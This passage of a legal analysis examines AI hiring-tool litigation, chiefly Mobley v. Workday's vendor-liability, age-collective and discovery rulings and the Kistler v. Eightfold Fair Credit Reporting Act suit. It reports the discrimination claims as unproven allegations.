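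Schellmann's statement that intent makes no difference in US law now has to be assessed separately for private lawsuits and EEOC enforcement. It remains broadly right about what a private applicant may argue in court under Title VII, subject to the employer's defences. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Several former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, and a company that relied on it could still lose a private lawsuit.

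Schellmann also said that where there is discrimination, intended or not, "the federal investigators might investigate you and bring a case forward." The EEOC can no longer realistically be expected to do that for unintended discrimination under Title VII. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the agency before suing, and can go to court if it declines to act, but she would not have the EEOC's power to demand the employer's pass rates during an investigation.

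## Mobley v. Workday and whether a vendor can be sued

In the Orrick interview, before her book *The Algorithm* came out, Schellmann warned employers that "everyone thinks" a court would hold the company using a hiring tool responsible, "not the vendor", because that company bought the tool and makes the final decisions. In July 2024, six months after the book came out, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that rejected applicants could sue a vendor directly. Schellmann does not appear to have commented publicly on the case.

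### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegation that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruiting platform and was rejected every time. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He says another employer, Unum, rejected him 55 minutes after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

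Mobley argues that software could infer his race and age from his résumé, which shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He does not say that he told anyone his race or age. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these tests.

Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than the employers. Workday argues in its defence that it only supplies software, and that its customers choose which features to switch on, configure them and decide whom to reject. This argument is also Schellmann's second reason.

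Whether 100 rejections in a row are strong evidence depends on how often similar applicants succeed. If each application independently had a 10% chance of passing the first screen, the chance of 100 failures would be about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of passing were 3%, nearly 5% of applicants would have the same streak. The rejection from Unum is better evidence that a program acted alone, because it came at 1:50 a.m., when few recruiters work. It doesn't show why the program rejected him, or whether Workday or Unum had set the rule.

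### Three ways to reach a vendor

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, but according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. She let him rewrite the complaint and also argue that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent of the employers.

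The EEOC backed all three theories that April in an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case. It was apparently the agency's first such brief about AI bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*. In the *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), the agency took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true, but argued that if they were, federal discrimination law covered Workday.

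The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly "procures" employees for employers. The EEOC argued that such agencies have always screened and referred candidates, even those who come to them. It cited an Alabama case in which a county personnel board counted as an employment agency although the plaintiff had applied before the board tested her. Lin read "procures" more narrowly in her order of 12 July 2024. She held that procuring employees means finding them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn. She dismissed the employment agency theory without allowing him another attempt.

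An indirect employer controls someone's access to a job with somebody else. The leading case, from 1973, concerned a hospital that allegedly kept a male nurse from female patients who wanted to hire him. Workday objected that it does not control its customers, who can stop using its tools whenever they like. The EEOC answered that the patients could have gone to another hospital too, and that what matters is control over the applicant's access. Lin did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer, because Mobley had already succeeded on the agent theory.

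That theory begins with Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA, which all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers did this. Lin saw no difference between an agent that used a person and one that used a program, because earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it.

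She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell its customers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim against the employers. But Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and the vendor would pay nothing.

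### The spreadsheet

Workday had compared itself with Microsoft, which does not become a tax preparer when someone uses Excel to do their taxes. The EEOC replied that Excel makes no decisions about anyone's taxes, whereas Mobley alleged that Workday's system itself rejected or advanced candidates.

Lin made a similar distinction. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. By contrast, Mobley alleges that Workday's tools use machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others.

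The distinction is sensible but will be awkward to apply. Schellmann told Orrick that the system employers use to track applications is "a sophisticated spreadsheet", and that some versions have AI added. The same product can therefore fall on either side of Lin's distinction, depending on which features a customer has switched on. If a customer typed in a fixed age limit, like the one the EEOC alleged against iTutorGroup, the software would be acting as a spreadsheet, and the vendor would probably not be liable as an agent.

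Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but knowledge alone does not show intent. He may ask to revive those claims if evidence of intent emerges. His disparate impact claims went ahead. Lin's order lists Workday's counsel as Orrick, the law firm whose podcast carried Schellmann's interview.

At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore decided that a vendor *can* be liable as an agent, and that Mobley had alleged facts that would make Workday one. The court has yet to weigh the evidence on whether Workday really acted as an agent. The ruling also doesn't change employers' own responsibility, so it undermines only the "not the vendor" part of Schellmann's remark.

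### Who may join

By 2025 four more applicants over 40 had joined Mobley, and he asked to bring the age claim as a collective action. Lin gave preliminary approval on 16 May 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

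Workday said the collective had no members because the company does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares a résumé with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Somebody rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final choice. She left the two sides to work out which ratings count as a recommendation, including whether "good" does.

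Workday also objected that employers use the features differently and that many applicants were unqualified. Lin replied that all the members shared one question, whether Workday's AI puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. Being made to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury, so members seeking an order to stop the practice would not have to show that they would otherwise have got the job. Qualifications could matter later, when individuals ask for money.

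Workday also raised the size of the group, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period and that notices might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not consider allegedly widespread discrimination a reason to notify fewer people. Schellmann says in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 488* that a biased résumé screener can do far more harm than one biased recruiter because some companies run millions of applications through it.

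In late July 2025 Lin held that the collective also covered applicants processed by AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. She ordered Workday to provide a list of the customers that had enabled the features. Applicants have no other practical way to find out which employers those were.

### Does the ADEA protect applicants from disparate impact?

The collective depends on disputed wording. The relevant part of the ADEA forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh in 2019, decided that this covers only existing employees. Title VII's equivalent passage expressly mentions applicants and the ADEA's does not, which supports their reading. But "any individual" is broader than "any employee",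 and an age discrimination law that ignored the effects of hiring rules would miss much of the problem.

Workday first raised the argument at a hearing in 2024. Lin said it had come too late, and that applicants could bring such claims anyway, following a 2017 decision from her own district. The dispute returned in 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, because doing so would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can still appeal after a final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit then sided with the other two courts, the age collective would lose its claim regardless of what the evidence showed about the software.

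On 6 March, Lin had also ruled on a Workday motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the coverage had overstated the order's importance and summed up its effect as "not much, carry on".

Workday next argued that California's discrimination statutes do not apply when it screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing in June, Lin called the argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She thought it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. On 22 June she let the California claims proceed because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its headquarters in the state. The applicants could still pursue those claims if the federal age claim fails.

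The same ruling let a disability claim proceed. The plaintiffs say Workday's software can reject people based on "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The EEOC had used almost the same example in the ADA guidance it later withdrew. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

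### What the applicants can now find out

Schellmann points out that applicants cannot see how a program judged them, and this was true of the plaintiffs before they sued. Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, has partly changed that. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it can look up a particular person's Candidate Skills Match score. Its contracts bar it from opening applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

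So the records exist, and a court can order their disclosure. Establishing this took more than two years of litigation, which few people could pursue alone over one rejection. In late May 2026, Law360 still listed a dispute in which the applicants sought information.

An applicant who learns that she was rated "low" still doesn't know which words in her résumé produced the rating, or how older applicants fared in general. If a vendor cannot explain its own scores, as Schellmann says of some, a court order cannot get an explanation from it.

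Tests comparing results across groups would be more useful for a disparate impact claim. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups, and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. If the tests are as reassuring as the company suggests, they are among the best evidence it could offer. The applicants have just as much reason to see them and check which groups and employers the tests covered.

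### Workday's attempt to break up the case

By September 2026, the plaintiffs were seeking to certify nationwide classes for discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If the court certifies the classes, their members would generally be bound without opting in. Workday says the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years.

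On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the motion. It also asked Lin to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she agrees, they would have to pursue their claims individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

Workday opposes a shared trial on the grounds that the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features rather than a single tool. These are Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which both measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them. The objection is serious because a finding that Spotlight disadvantages women would give a court very little evidence about Fetch. Lin's 2025 order treated Workday's AI as one policy, but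 expressly left the company free to show later that it does not work as one.

Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Anyone the AI did not process does not belong in the collective. But Workday hosts the application records and told the court in 2025 that it could look up scores, so Lin will presumably want to know whether the AI never scored these applicants or whether nobody has retrieved their scores.

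Workday's most damaging argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs need both for the first step of a disparate impact case. In 2025 Lin expected graduation years to serve as a stand-in for age, as they had in an earlier case against Google. Graduation years would misclassify people who took a degree late, but a rough analysis would help the applicants far more than none.

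Finally, Workday compares employers. In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe applying to 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and they report rejection or silence from both groups. That nearly defeats the claim of anyone who applied only to the second group. It is much weaker as evidence that the features do no harm, because most job applications fail whether or not the employer uses them.

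Suppose that 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones get an interview at employers that have a feature on, and that the rates are 10% and 9% at employers that have it off. Older applicants would fail to get an interview 94 times in 100 at the first group and 91 times in 100 at the second, so they would describe much the same experience with both. But the older applicants' interview rate would be 0.6 times the younger applicants' rate with the feature on and 0.9 times with it off. Finding that difference requires comparing older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, which is the analysis Workday says the plaintiffs lack.

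These are one side's arguments, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Another lawsuit does not require proof of discrimination. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a vendor whose software scores job applicants, in a California state court. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also governs background checks. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, uses it to score their likely success, and gives the score to employers without the applicants' knowledge. They argue that this makes the score a consumer report and Eightfold a consumer reporting agency. Eightfold denies the allegations.

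The Act would give applicants much of what Mobley has had to seek through discovery. Before obtaining a consumer report, an employer must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. It must also give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute any errors. For a wilful violation, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of financial loss, and the applicant wouldn't need pass rates for any group.

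The difficulty is whether Eightfold counts as a consumer reporting agency, which assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold fits that description reasonably well if it draws on outside sources and sells employers its own assessment. If it only processes the résumés an employer already holds, it can argue, much as Workday does, that it supplies software and the employer does the judging.
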